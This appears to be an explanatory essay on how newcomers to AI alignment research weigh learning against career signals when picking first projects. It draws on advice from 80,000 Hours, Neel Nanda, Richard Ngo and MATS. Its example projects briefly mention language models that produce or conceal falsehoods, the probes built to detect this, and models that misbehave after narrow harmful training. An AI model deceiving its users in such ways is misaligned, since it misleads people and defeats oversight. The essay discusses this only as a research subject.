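# Skill-building and career capital as reasons for choosing a first alignment project

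## What the argument is about

Alignment researchers look for technical ways to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. A capable but misaligned system, one with aims nobody wanted, might form and carry out plans that leave humanity with little say over its own future. *AI safety technical research*, a guide to entering the field from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do a lot of good, places the work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on current models to find risks and test remedies. Theoretical researchers reason, often mathematically, about how future systems could behave and what properties a safe one would need.

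People come to alignment research from software engineering, mathematics and other quantitative fields, and they usually begin with research they could not have designed alone. A first project is any research project a person does before they can choose and run one without help, so one person may do several. It might be a repeat of a published experiment with one condition changed, or a study that a mentor has sketched. Advisers disagree about how newcomers should choose among such projects. Many recommend considering what a project will teach and what it will show future employers, because a beginner's results are unlikely to make AI safer by themselves. Others reply that "I am learning" can justify any project, including one with no bearing on alignment.

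The disagreement is possible because a project has two kinds of effect. Its direct impact is the reduction in AI risk that comes from its results, apart from anything it does for the person who carried it out. Suppose a newcomer finds that a method for catching lies in one language model fails on another. To lower risk, the finding must be correct, and someone who builds or tests AI systems must hear of it and change a decision because of it. That change must also matter for systems more dangerous than the ones in the experiment. A theory of change (some authors write "theory of impact") is a stated chain of steps like this, from a project's results to lower risk. A beginner controls the early steps but has little influence over the later ones.

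The newcomer can gain a good deal even if every later step fails. She has learned to rebuild someone else's experiment and to tell a real failure from a bug, and she keeps those skills even if another group published the same finding a month earlier. Conversely, someone who runs routine tests for a large team may contribute to an important result but learn little. A person's new skills, such as debugging a training run, are also much easier to assess than the value of the research. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers disagree so sharply about which approaches will work that some believe certain strategies would increase the risk.

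### Career capital and the advice of 80,000 Hours

Career capital usually means the skills, connections, credentials and money that a person gains from a project or job and that let them do more good later. *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, a chapter in the 2023 edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide, groups skills with knowledge and suggests asking where one will learn fastest. Connections include future collaborators and mentors as well as influential people. Credentials cover far more than degrees, since a programmer's public code can serve as well as a certificate. The guide measures money as "runway", the length of time a person could live comfortably without income, and recommends at least six months of it, or 12 to 18 months for anyone who may want to make a major career change. The chapter also adds character to the list, because colleagues shape a person's honesty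 and judgement, and others must be able to trust someone who faces a high-stakes decision.

Many people know the phrase "career capital" from Cal Newport's book of career advice, *So Good They Can't Ignore You*. *My notes from So Good They Can't Ignore You by Cal Newport* summarizes the lesson as improving obsessively at a skill that is in demand, in a way that others can see. Newport was writing about how to get work that one loves. 80,000 Hours also used the idea to compare early jobs by how much good they would allow a person to do afterwards.

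In the mid-2010s, 80,000 Hours favoured flexible career capital, which is useful in many different jobs. Effective Altruism Concepts' reference page *Career capital* gives the reasoning that the less certain people are about their future career, the more they need skills and contacts that keep their options open. Management consulting fitted this well because it offers training in general problem-solving, a respected name and experience of several industries. 80,000 Hours placed it at the top of a ranking of careers, along with technology entrepreneurship.

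Some readers took the ranking more seriously than 80,000 Hours wished. According to a December 2017 entry in *Our mistakes*, the organisation's public list of its errors, some engaged readers had come to focus on consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups. By then the staff thought these were rarely the best early choices for someone who wanted to work on the organisation's top-ranked problems. They blamed too much emphasis on flexibility. They added that jobs with high immediate impact can also build good career capital, and that in some of the fields they recommended, a committed person was valued much more now than later, which made years of preparation less worthwhile. A year later, the staff admitted that the old article was still online and still misrepresented their views. They had drafted two replacements but published neither, for lack of writing time.

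80,000 Hours published a fuller correction in 2019, *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths, policy, startups*. It mainly argues that career capital is worth having for the positions it opens, and that the most valuable positions usually require specialised knowledge that consultants do not acquire. Consultants instead learn about whatever industries their clients are in. Even skills that sound general may not transfer. Consultants learn to improve the systems of large companies, but the non-profits that 80,000 Hours recommended mostly had fewer than 50 employees and needed people to set systems up. The article compares consulting with a job at a good non-profit on each part of career capital and finds consulting clearly ahead only on savings. It estimates that a person with an offer from a top consulting firm has at least a 65% chance of finding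 something better by searching more widely.

The organisation also explained that its view had changed because it had grown more confident about which problems mattered most, and because the careers it recommended had shifted towards policy and research in niche areas. Flexible career capital is useful to people who don't know what they will work on, and it loses value once they decide. The article still describes consulting as a sensible start for people who plan to work on global health, where unusual specialised knowledge matters less. Its example of such knowledge is familiarity with the alignment problem. The supporting evidence was thin. Staff informally compared people they had advised over seven years, and saw no sign that those who had spent time in corporate jobs came back with more useful skills or into more senior positions. They conceded that these people were not obviously worse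 off either.

Not everyone in the movement agreed. Richard Ngo, who was then working in AI safety, argued in *The career and the community* (2019) that people often become influential through broad career capital and only partly through particular skills. His example was Jason Matheny, whose networks, credentials and knowledge of American politics made Ngo optimistic about CSET, the policy research centre Matheny led. Ngo thought most members of the movement should spend their first few years building this kind of capital, often outside its own organisations. He also thought that the important skills transfer fairly well between jobs, and that a doctorate matters more for teaching someone to do good research than for expertise on its topic. He described these points as assumptions he had not thoroughly justified. The Matheny example could also support the opposing view, because his contacts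 and experience were in the field in which the centre works.

80,000 Hours has continued to favour relevant capital, but its view of which mistake readers are making has changed. Its 2023 guide recommends transferable capital early on if all else is equal, but adds that all else is often not equal, because the most valuable jobs tend to require a speciality. By February 2024, in *Our new series on building skills*, the staff were worried about readers who had gone too far the other way, choosing jobs for immediate impact and neglecting to build career capital. The 2026 edition's chapter *Career capital* opens with a woman who went straight from university to a non-profit, soon found that she could advance no further, and returned to the corporate sector for several years to train. Yet in a companion chapter, *Which jobs best advance your career?*, co-founder Benjamin Todd writes that the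 concept might have misled him if he had known it when he started the organisation. He would probably have concluded that a job in investing offered more career capital than founding a non-profit, and he now believes the reverse.

### Three claims about learning

People who defend a first project for what it teaches may be making any of three claims, and an argument for a weak one is often mistaken for an argument for a strong one.

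- Learning is one benefit of a first project.
- Learning is the main benefit of a first project.
- Learning is a sufficient reason for any project.

Let *D* be a project's direct impact, and let *L* be the value of what its author gains from it, measured as the extra direct impact those gains make possible in later work. Saying that learning is one benefit means that *L* is greater than zero, which hardly anyone would deny. Saying that it is the main benefit means that *L* is greater than *D* for a typical first project. This is an empirical claim and could be false, for instance if the author never does any later work on AI risk. Saying that learning is sufficient means that a positive *L* justifies a project regardless of *D* and of what else the person could have done with the time.

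Even if learning is the main benefit of a first project, it is not a sufficient reason to choose that project. Suppose two projects each have a direct impact *D* of 1, but the learning *L* is worth 10 from one and 4 from the other. Learning is the main benefit of both, yet someone who picks the second gives up more than half of the available value. Since almost any demanding work teaches something, a rule that accepts every project with a positive *L* rules out almost nothing. It would even accept projects with a negative *D*. 80,000 Hours reports such a case from biology in *Our mistakes*. Before 2019, one of its advisers was too relaxed about the risks of some research, and the person advised published work to advance their career, then came to regret it because it might have contributed to dangerous technology.

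*L* also depends on what happens afterwards. On this measure, skills are worth a great deal if the person goes on to use them against AI risk, and nothing otherwise. Ngo, who holds that early work usually matters much less than later work, gives the same warning in *The career and the community*, observing that many people keep accumulating career capital and never use it for their real goals. So a person can firmly believe that learning is the main benefit of a first project and still reject the idea that it justifies any project. 80,000 Hours takes roughly this position. Its 2023 guide makes career capital the usual priority in a first job or two, but advises against taking harmful roles to get it.

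Even if learning is the main benefit, how best to learn is still an open question. Todd's remark about founding 80,000 Hours implies that trying to do something useful can be the quickest way to acquire skills. If so, a person who cares only about *L* might still choose the project with the most ambitious *D*.

### Three candidate projects

Three imaginary projects illustrate the choice. Each takes three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours, and the same newcomer could do any of them. She programs well, has taken a machine learning course and has published no research.

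Project A replicates and extends a published result on detecting deception in an open model, a language model whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. The original researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is producing a statement that it has the information to recognise as false. The newcomer rebuilds the data and the probe from the published description and checks whether she gets the same accuracy. Then she tries something new, such as applying the probe to a second model or to cases where the model misleads by leaving out a fact. The timetable is realistic for a strong programmer. 80,000 Hours reports that Google DeepMind's safety team has treated reproducing a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours as a rough test for its research engineers. At the end she has public code and a short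 paper stating where the probe works and where it fails.

In Project B, the newcomer works in a strong engineering team to improve training efficiency on a general machine-learning benchmark, which is a fixed task with an agreed score. Training is more efficient when a model reaches a given score with less computation. She takes over one part of the team's training code, where she might change the order of the training data or the rule that adjusts the model's parameters after each step. She tests every change against the team's current best version and submits the ones that help for review by experienced engineers. The task is not specific to alignment, and a faster method would help anyone who trains models of that type. She finishes with a measured reduction in computation, if she finds one, and with code that her colleagues have reviewed line by line.

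Project C is the newcomer's own attempt at a core alignment problem. She chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in a theoretical report, and other researchers have proposed and criticised solutions. She reads those attempts, writes down her own approach and looks for a case in which a model could satisfy it and still mislead its users. When she finds one, she revises the approach or drops it. She may run a small experiment if an idea allows it, but most of the work is reasoning on paper, and nobody assigns the next step. After three months she has an essay containing either a proposal or an account of why her approach fails.

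## The case for choosing first projects by what they teach

On this view, the newcomer should choose among the three projects mainly by what she would learn to do in 500 hours, and give much less weight to whether the results lower any risk. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published an unusually detailed plan of this kind in a September 2025 guide for people entering his field. Researchers in this field try to understand a model by examining its parameters and the activity they produce. Nanda does this work to make AI of human level and beyond safer, but he asks beginners to focus almost entirely on learning the craft for the first weeks.

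### Nanda's three stages

The first stage covers the basics and lasts at most a month, which Nanda counts as about 200 working hours. The beginner programs a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. She learns enough linear algebra to think easily in vectors and matrices, and practises a handful of core techniques, including the probes of Project A, until she can code each one herself. In one exercise she has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. She subtracts a small model's average internal activity on the sad prompts from its average on the happy ones, adds the difference to the model's activity as it writes, and checks whether a second model rates the new text as happier. Nanda wants her to skim most papers and read at least one closely. He warns that academics in particular often spend months reading before they write any code.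 She probably won't feel ready after a month, but he tells her to move on anyway, because she will learn which gaps matter by doing a real project.

The second stage is two to four weeks of mini-projects, throwaway exercises that take one to five days each. Nanda divides research into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing a hypothesis and writing up the result. Mini-projects train exploration and testing. He tells beginners to extend a published paper or take an idea from a mentor rather than devise their own problem. One of his suggestions is close to Project A: rebuild some published truth probes on a newer model, then try to break them. She doesn't need a plan while exploring, but she should change her approach if she has learned nothing in two hours, and she can drop the problem after two or three dead ends. Once she has a hunch, she should try to disprove it, starting by listing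 ways it could be false for five minutes.

Every mini-project ends with a post-mortem of at least an hour. The beginner reviews what worked and what failed, identifies her mistakes, and decides what to do differently in the next project. A failed project can therefore teach her as much as a successful one.

In the third stage she works in sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint she does another post-mortem and decides whether to continue or pivot. She pivots by default, on Nanda's advice, and continues only if the project is going very well. This guards against a beginner's attachment to her first ambitious idea, and after several sprints she should still arrive at a longer project worth the time. She also starts on the parts of research she has so far avoided. She sets aside an hour to write down at least 20 ideas and rates them, and she writes up the sprints that went well, partly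 because public work is a credential.

Nanda deliberately puts his warning about research fads after the mini-projects, because he does not want beginners to worry about novelty while their only goal is to learn. When the sprints begin, he asks them to pay somewhat more attention to whether a project is exciting or impactful.

### Why the fast skills come first

Nanda orders research skills by the length of their feedback loops, the time between making a decision and learning whether it was a good one. A programming error may show up within minutes, while a poor choice of problem can take months to notice. The table applies his ordering to the newcomer's 500 hours. Nanda gives only rough ranges (hours, days, weeks, months), so the exact loop lengths are illustrative. The last column assumes a 40-hour week, with each loop starting as soon as the previous one ends.

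| Length of loop | Skills Nanda places in this range | Loops in 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Writing and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result | 250 |
| 2 days | Exploring without getting stuck; grasping the field's concepts; writing up | 31 |
| 2 weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to pivot; spotting bad ideas early | 6 |
| 3 months | Coming up with good research ideas | 1 |

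A beginner who gets 250 chances to catch her own errors will get better at catching them, but choosing one problem will teach her very little about choosing good ones. If the project fails, she often cannot tell whether the idea or her code was bad. Nanda therefore treats fast skills, such as catching errors, as the base for later learning slow ones, such as choosing problems.

Research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, is the slowest skill to develop. In *My Research Process* (May 2025), Nanda compares a new researcher's intuition to an untrained neural network, which needs many varied examples before it performs well. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, described the same shortage of examples in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). Testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback on her judgement only a few times a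 year. Olah suggests that in the meantime she collect feedback that is easier to get but less reliable. She can ask a mentor to rate a list of her ideas from 1 to 10 and discuss the disagreements, or watch what happens when someone else publishes an idea she once had.

Nanda has a second reason for postponing taste. People usually become confident in a research direction well before their intuitions justify it, so a beginner who relies on her taste may commit firmly to a bad idea. He considers one or two such disappointments educational, especially during the mini-projects, when they waste only days. When a reader asked how a beginner could tell whether a question was novel, he replied that this was also a matter of taste and that beginners should not care at first.

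Richard Ngo gives similar advice about alignment research in general, but he also wants fast feedback so that people can find out how well the work suits them. He thinks the difference between being a great and a mediocre fit for a job usually matters more than the difference in impact between two AI safety jobs, and that people discover their fit by doing something concrete and seeing how quickly they improve. He advises people who have decided on alignment research but are not yet machine-learning researchers to put empirical skill ahead of further reading about the alignment problem. He suggests they take practical coding courses, replicate papers, and then try to improve on the techniques in them.

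Four arguments, which differ a good deal in strength, support this kind of advice. Nanda and Ngo do not set them out as a list.

### A novice's results are rarely valuable

Toby Shevlane, who wrote advice for new researchers while finishing a doctorate in AI governance, estimates that 80 to 100% of a beginner's project ideas are bad. Nanda tells beginners to assume that any result, especially an exciting one, is false until they have tried hard to refute it. Ngo thinks most research fails no matter who does it, and that whole research directions fail as well as single projects. If they are right, a first project's direct impact, *D*, will usually be close to zero, and even modest learning will be worth more.

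Yet Ngo also calls research heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects produce most of the value, and in such a field the average can be high even when success is rare. If one novice project in 50 achieves something worth 100 and the other 49 achieve nothing, the average *D* is 2, and learning is the main benefit only if it is worth more than 2. The argument holds only if novices almost never produce the rare, very valuable results.

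People in the field disagree about that. The researcher Jan Kulveit replied to Shevlane that the best early-career work in AI safety seems to come from people who follow their curiosity and ignore authority. He cited an influential theoretical paper on mesa-optimizers, trained models that develop their own objectives. Another participant answered that the paper's junior authors had talked a great deal with established researchers while writing it. Nanda reports that newcomers to interpretability often publish a paper at a top conference after a few months under his supervision. A conference paper may do nothing to lower risk, but Nanda's report and the dispute over the mesa-optimizers paper both suggest that novices are weakest at finding ideas and testing them alone. The case for ignoring *D* is therefore strong for a novice working alone on her own idea, but weaker for one who carries out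 an experienced researcher's idea with regular criticism.

### Early skills have longer to pay off

Suppose a project raises the value of a person's later work by *g* per month, and she has *T* months of work left when it ends. What she learned is then worth *L* = *gT*. Take someone with 60 months of work ahead of her and a three-month project that makes her 10% more productive. If she does it first, she has 57 months left, and the gain is worth 5.7 months of ordinary work. If she waits until month 30, she has 27 months left, and the gain is worth 2.7. She also loses less by going three months without useful results at the start, because her results would have been poor then anyway.

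The arithmetic is sound, but *L* counts only later work on AI risk, so *T* shrinks if she takes a job elsewhere or a tool makes the skill unnecessary. Also, *g* can be negative. Nanda observes in *My Research Process* that people from other fields sometimes bring counterproductive habits of judgement, and a bad habit acquired early can do damage for longer.

One version of the argument holds that skills matter most during a few critical periods. A young, mathematically inclined newcomer asked Connor Leahy, of the AI company Conjecture, how to help, and was surprised to be told to move to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a technology company. Leahy reasoned that AI development will pass through pivotal points at which important projects need leaders who are both competent and trustworthy. The newcomer turned this into a strategy called "info maxing", gathering useful skills and ways of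 thinking as quickly as possible to be ready for such a point. They wanted to acquire, among other things, technical understanding, leadership skills and a clear idea of what a good outcome would be. Because they expected advanced AI soon, they thought that spending ten years building a reputation through research would be too slow. Nine months in, they were starting organisations, expecting about ten attempts before one succeeded, and working on a research agenda about how to recognise agency in neural networks.

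For a person following this plan, *L* is the probability that a critical moment comes, times the probability that they are in a position to act, times the difference their competence would make. If the first probability is a half and the second is one in a hundred, the preparation gets used in one case in 200, which could still be worthwhile if the stakes were high enough. But nobody can check progress in preparing for a crisis that has not happened, and almost any demanding experience can pass for preparation. The newcomer reports being able to do about twice as much work as a year before, which is evidence of greater capacity but little evidence of leadership in an emergency. The subject of the practice matters even here. The newcomer repeats the common advice to practise on hard problems before attempting alignment, then adds that working on alignment itself is more useful.

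### A novice cannot yet judge impact

Shevlane's advice rests mainly on this argument. He compares the new researcher to a start-up founder, who knows that most early ideas will fail and so builds a cheap version, sees whether customers want it and changes course quickly. The researcher's customers are other people in her field, and their reactions should guide her because she does not yet know what is impactful. He recommends writing down at least ten project ideas, asking someone senior to pick out the best, and noticing when a listener becomes really interested. His own doctorate changed direction this way. When AI researchers reacted angrily on Twitter to OpenAI's announcement of the language model GPT-2, he spent a day collecting and sorting their posts instead of doing his planned work. Colleagues were more excited by the collection than he had expected, and he later made the episode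 a case study in his thesis.

Nanda's remarks on early confidence support Shevlane's premise. But if a novice cannot judge impact, she has a reason to rely on someone who can, for example by asking a senior person to rank ten ideas, and no reason to treat all projects as equally good. The judgement she learns will depend on whom she asks. If she joins the benchmark team of Project B and follows its members' enthusiasm, she will learn to recognise ideas that make training cheaper. Kulveit worried about a related effect. He thinks most people can retrain their intuitions considerably in about three years, so someone who starts with an important question may drift to a neighbouring one that has supervisors and established methods. The participant who had disputed his example agreed that this was a risk, but would still bet against any particular junior researcher's intuition. In this person's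 experience, beginners' ideas are mostly bad because they do not know the existing work, misunderstand what the field is trying to achieve, or lack hands-on experience.

Senior researchers' judgement can also be wrong. In a reply that Olah collected in *Research Taste Exercises*, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy traced most of his research errors to listening to respected mentors. Olah saw much truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be asked for advice. Experts also change their minds about the value of whole fields. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, said that Nanda used to see a low chance of mechanistic interpretability being an incredibly big deal, and now sees a high chance of it being a medium one. A beginner who had entered the field a few years earlier hoping to fully reverse-engineer a model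 would have relied on an estimate that an expert later revised.

A beginner can still make some rough judgements herself. Shevlane wants beginners to imagine that their project has produced a strong and unexpected conclusion, and to ask whether it would matter to anyone, for instance by changing which rules a government should adopt. Shevlane does not ask them for a detailed theory of change. If Project A succeeds, people who want to detect deception in models will know where one method fails. If Project B succeeds, training will become cheaper, including for companies whose systems might be dangerous. She can see that difference without research taste, although she could not say how large it is.

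### Doing research teaches faster than reading about it

In his earlier guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda told beginners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting with models. Ngo finds that people from physics and mathematics overestimate how much theory they need. He says that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start research in deep learning, and that coding ability matters far more. Another adviser, on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that he thought he had understood the machine-learning papers he read until he tried to use their methods. He recommends learning each technique when a project calls for it.

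Some people do start too early. One reader of that advice pointed out that a beginner might be better off taking a course in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward, before attempting a project in it. The adviser conceded that his suggestion would not suit everybody. BlueDot's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?*, written for graduates of its technical course, sets the modest minimum of being comfortable completing a simple coding project alone, including reading code and fixing errors. The newcomer in the example easily meets that minimum.

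The evidence for the general claim is teachers' experience. Nanda had supervised more than 20 papers by the time he wrote *How I Think About My Research Process*. He says there that his method has worked for him and others, and he hopes it will work in any empirical science with short feedback loops. That is a lot of experience, but he chose the people he supervised and doesn't compare them with similar people who read for longer first. Also, only part of alignment research is empirical work with short feedback loops. A theorist working on Project C has no experiment to run every two hours and may wait weeks to find out that an idea has failed.

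### Where the arguments stop

Together, the arguments make a good case for practicing before taking on an ambitious project, and against Project C as a first project for most people. In Project C the newcomer begins with the skill that takes longest to learn and has few ways to discover that she is wrong. Ngo warns junior researchers like her to assume that conceptual work is useless until someone turns it into code or proofs, and that they will have to do this themselves. Olah warns against trying to find the perfect problem or have a brilliant insight before doing any hands-on work. He suggests that people first help with someone else's project or do a short one of their own.

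The four arguments do not decide between Project A and Project B. In both, the newcomer starts from a problem that others have defined and runs experiments that give quick results. Project B may well be the better training in engineering, because experienced colleagues review her code. But its subject is irrelevant only if she can use what she learns from it in alignment work as fully as what she would learn from Project A, and if three months in the benchmark team will not affect what she works on next. The arguments support neither assumption.

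Nanda gives some reason to doubt the first. He says that research taste often carries over poorly from other fields, and he tells experienced researchers entering interpretability to expect to relearn some of their instincts. His advice not to worry about which project to choose also has limits. All his suggested starter projects are in interpretability, and several concern safety directly, such as how a model comes to refuse a request or why training on a narrow harmful task can make it misbehave in general. A beginner who picked one at random would still be practising on alignment. He also wants impact to begin to count after a month of basics and two to four weeks of mini-projects, or six to eight weeks in total, whereas Project B takes about twelve.

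A reader asked Nanda how long to spend choosing a research agenda before learning the basics of any. He recommended trying something, perhaps a weekend project, because that would tell the reader more about whether the work suited them than further reading would. He added that trying things is less helpful to someone whose priority is to think hard about theories of change. His own team does not choose work for its training value; he writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it now aims for impact on critical safety problems and checks its progress on tasks it can test with today's models.

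The adviser who recommended learning techniques as a project calls for them also argued that someone with six months to spend on learning might as well spend them on an alignment project. If the project fails, the field is no worse off than if the person had studied mathematics. The same reasoning favours Project A over Project B when both would teach equally useful things. If Project B would teach more, the choice depends on how much of it the newcomer could use later. Suppose she would learn 10 units from Project B and could use 60% of them in alignment work, while she would learn 8 units from Project A and could use 90% of them. Project A is then worth 7.2 and Project B 6, even if neither has any direct impact. If she could use 80% of what Project B taught her, it would be worth 8 and she should choose it.

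## The case for choosing first projects by what they show others

After finishing Project A, the newcomer can rebuild a published experiment and find her own bugs, but a stranger reading her job application cannot tell. The stranger needs a signal, meaning hard-to-fake evidence of ability that an employer, mentor or funder can check. Public code, a short paper or a recommendation from someone who worked with her could serve as one.

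Skills and signals both count towards *L*, the value of what a project does for its author, but they help her at different times. A skill helps her every working day, whether or not anyone knows she has it, while a signal helps at the few moments when someone else decides whether to hire, supervise or pay her. The signal also loses much of its value once she has the job. A project can provide one with hardly any of the other. If she leaves her results on her laptop, she has learned nearly as much as if she had published them but has nothing to show. Having her name added to a friend's paper that she barely worked on gives her a signal but teaches her almost nothing.

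### The hiring manager's bet

Nanda describes hiring as a bet that a manager makes on little information, since it is hard to learn much about people before working with them. The setting is also somewhat adversarial, because every applicant tries to look like the perfect fit. Managers therefore rely on evidence that a weaker applicant could not easily produce.

Suppose 100 people apply for a post and 10 of them would do it well. A manager who picks at random has a 10% chance of a good hire. Suppose also that six of the ten strong applicants have published a careful experiment, and so have four of the other 90. Picking at random from those ten raises the chance to 60%, but the manager passes over four strong applicants who published nothing. A research lead at the alignment organisation Timaeus explains in *So you want to work on technical AI safety* that employers accept this because rejecting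 a good candidate generally does them much less harm than hiring a bad one.

Nanda advises applicants to do good research and share it. He calls public research a newcomer's best credential, whether she wants a job, a doctorate or informal work with a mentor, and he thinks it counts equally whether she did it at a prestigious university or alone. If her record is strong enough, interviewers may only need to check for warning signs and confirm that she can write code and run experiments. Finished projects are also some evidence of productivity and conscientiousness, which he finds very hard to judge in an interview. They are weaker evidence of engineering skill, because a short paper with a few files of code does not show whether its author could work in a codebase shared with hundreds of colleagues. Poor engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down researchers who otherwise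 seem promising.

A career adviser at 80,000 Hours now thinks that well-documented ability creates hires that would not otherwise happen, as well as helping some applicants at others' expense. The adviser used to see mostly the second effect. Employers start out pessimistic about applicants, and if they cannot verify anyone's skills, they may hire nobody. In the example, a manager who insists on at least even odds would leave the post empty unless some applicants had published.

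### What each kind of evidence costs and shows

The newcomer could write up Project A in several forms, and anyone who supervised her could vouch for her. The table combines Nanda's remarks about effort with inferences about what an employer could learn from each.

| Evidence | Cost beyond the research itself | What it shows | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Writing time | Initiative, clear reasoning, some technical skill | Whether the results are correct |
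| arXiv paper | A little more writing; an established author's endorsement for a first submission | The same, plus knowledge of earlier work | Whether the results are correct |
| Workshop paper | Submission and a fairly undemanding peer review | Reviewers found the work worth discussing | Whether it would survive closer checking |
| Conference paper | Considerably more work, preferably with a co-author who knows the conventions | The work met a high standard of review | Who had the ideas and made the decisions |
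| Trusted reference | Usually months of work with someone the employer respects | Speed, independence, response to criticism | How candid the referee is |

arXiv is a public archive where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Nanda thinks that turning a careful blog post into an arXiv paper takes little extra effort, and that newcomers overestimate the standard expected there and at workshops. Conference papers carry more prestige, but the review is noisy. He cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which a second panel would have rejected half of the papers that the first had picked out for special attention. He adds that interpretability researchers care less about peer review than most academics do. A blog post can therefore be worth more than its low cost suggests. The Timaeus research lead learned after joining that one of his own posts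 had carried a fair amount of weight in the decision to hire him.

References vary the most in usefulness. Nanda considers most of them useless because referees, particularly in the United States, praise nearly everyone, but he makes an exception for referees the manager knows and trusts. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, heard much the same when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Managers learned little from ordinary academic recommendations, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". They valued having worked with a candidate themselves, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, above interviews, credentials and even publications. MATS attributes this to a shortage of senior researchers. A team with nobody free to train a weak recruit has to avoid hiring one.

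MATS has an interest in this conclusion because its fellows leave with such references, and it describes its report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. But its interviewees also said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. The same doubt applies to a conference paper that a newcomer wrote with an experienced mentor.

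### Contacts, credentials and being known

Ngo's case for broad career capital was partly a reply to 80,000 Hours, which had begun to say that the movement lacked people with specific skills. He worried that readers would focus on skills and neglect contacts and credentials. In his view, much of the value of getting into Harvard or the start-up programme Y Combinator comes from what admission signals and from access to people and money. These advantages are hard to state precisely, so people who choose careers by explicit argument tend to leave them out. He accepted that credentials are often overrated, and that becoming as skilled as possible is often the best way to get both credentials and contacts.

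The MATS interviews support Ngo's view that contacts are important, but not his view of where to make them. He thought contacts outside the movement were worth more because they increase the number of people everyone in the movement can reach. But an alignment team deciding whether to hire a beginner wants to hear from someone inside the field. If the newcomer follows Ngo's advice in Project B, she may meet people who will be useful to her in ten years, but an alignment researcher may not know how to interpret praise from most of them.

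The 80,000 Hours adviser sums up his advice as "get good, be known". He often meets ambitious students who think they will have failed unless they get a job at a well-known effective altruist organisation straight after university. Like Newport, he tells them to build rare and useful skills first, and to make those skills evident to people who have never worked with them. As a test, he asks how an acquaintance would finish the sentence "they're the person who…" a year from now. Publishing early also helps a beginner learn, because it attracts criticism. He warns against working hard in the wrong direction for three months without asking anyone's opinion, and each of the newcomer's candidate projects would last that long.

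### What employers say, and how many people apply

Other recent research among employers broadly supports Nanda's view. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Benjamin Todd and a colleague surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations. The respondents strongly recommended working in public, through projects, blog posts, comments or videos, because employers need to know that an applicant can do the work and is energetic and reasonable. Several said that a short course or fellowship could teach a talented person enough about AI to be employable, except in technical research.

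BlueDot staff spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers' main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently. They said a few impressive projects could substitute for years of professional experience, and that a strong record in another field also counted if the applicant had thought seriously about the risks of AI. BlueDot adds that employers see its course as a strong signal of motivation, though it has an interest in reporting this. 80,000 Hours, BlueDot and MATS all report what managers say they want, and none of them compared this with whom the managers went on to hire.

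Job advertisements suggest that research papers are the right evidence for only some jobs. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Weronika Zurek (2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board. Research was the most common skill label, appearing on 43% of postings. But at six large AI developers the share was 37%, below software engineering at 39% and information security at 49%. The labels cover only the main skills for each job, and organisations fill many jobs without advertising. Still, for an engineering job at one of these companies, the reviewed code from Project B might impress more than the short paper from Project A.

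Entry is also competitive. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* lists 69 open roles taken directly from organisations' recruitment systems. Only 11 state a minimum length of experience, with a median of four years. That is a tiny sample, but it is consistent with *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on the subject, which describes a strong supply of young technical researchers and too few senior ones to mentor them. The programmes meant to help people enter the field have also become more competitive. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* doubted whether hiring only the top 1% of applicants suits a field that may need to grow quickly.

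### Whether AI-written work has weakened papers as evidence

A published experiment is a good signal only while weak applicants find it hard to produce one. If AI tools wrote much of the code and text for the 100 applicants in the earlier example, nine of the ten strong applicants might have a presentable experiment, but so might 27 of the other 90. A manager choosing among these 36 people would have a 25% chance of a good hire, down from 60%, even though more of the strong applicants would have something to show.

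The evidence that this is happening is indirect. In September 2025 Nanda said that a beginner's email discussing a researcher's work is no longer strong evidence of interest in it, because a language model can write the discussion. He thought that doing research that builds on the work still took a fair amount of effort, though the tools have improved since then. MATS's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI-generated code is poorly designed, while junior engineers often accept it and leave a messy codebase that someone must later rewrite. Tidy public code is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that its owner can tell good code from bad. The same interviewees ranked experience of working with a candidate above publications, but MATS attributes that to the shortage of supervisors and does not report that anyone had stopped trusting papers.

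Honest papers could lose value too. The organisations that MATS interviewed expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors for technical work and care more about research taste and judgement. A paper might still show that its author can run a standard experiment, but few employers would need that ability. The newcomer could respond by reporting her decisions as well as her results, such as why she chose each test and what she abandoned. Employers and mentors can also watch applicants work. Depending on the mentor, MATS already adds coding tests, work tests, interviews and reference checks to its written application.

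### Where learning and showing part

In many projects, a newcomer learns a lot and produces work they can show others. The choice gets harder when a project is much better for learning than for producing work to show, or the reverse.

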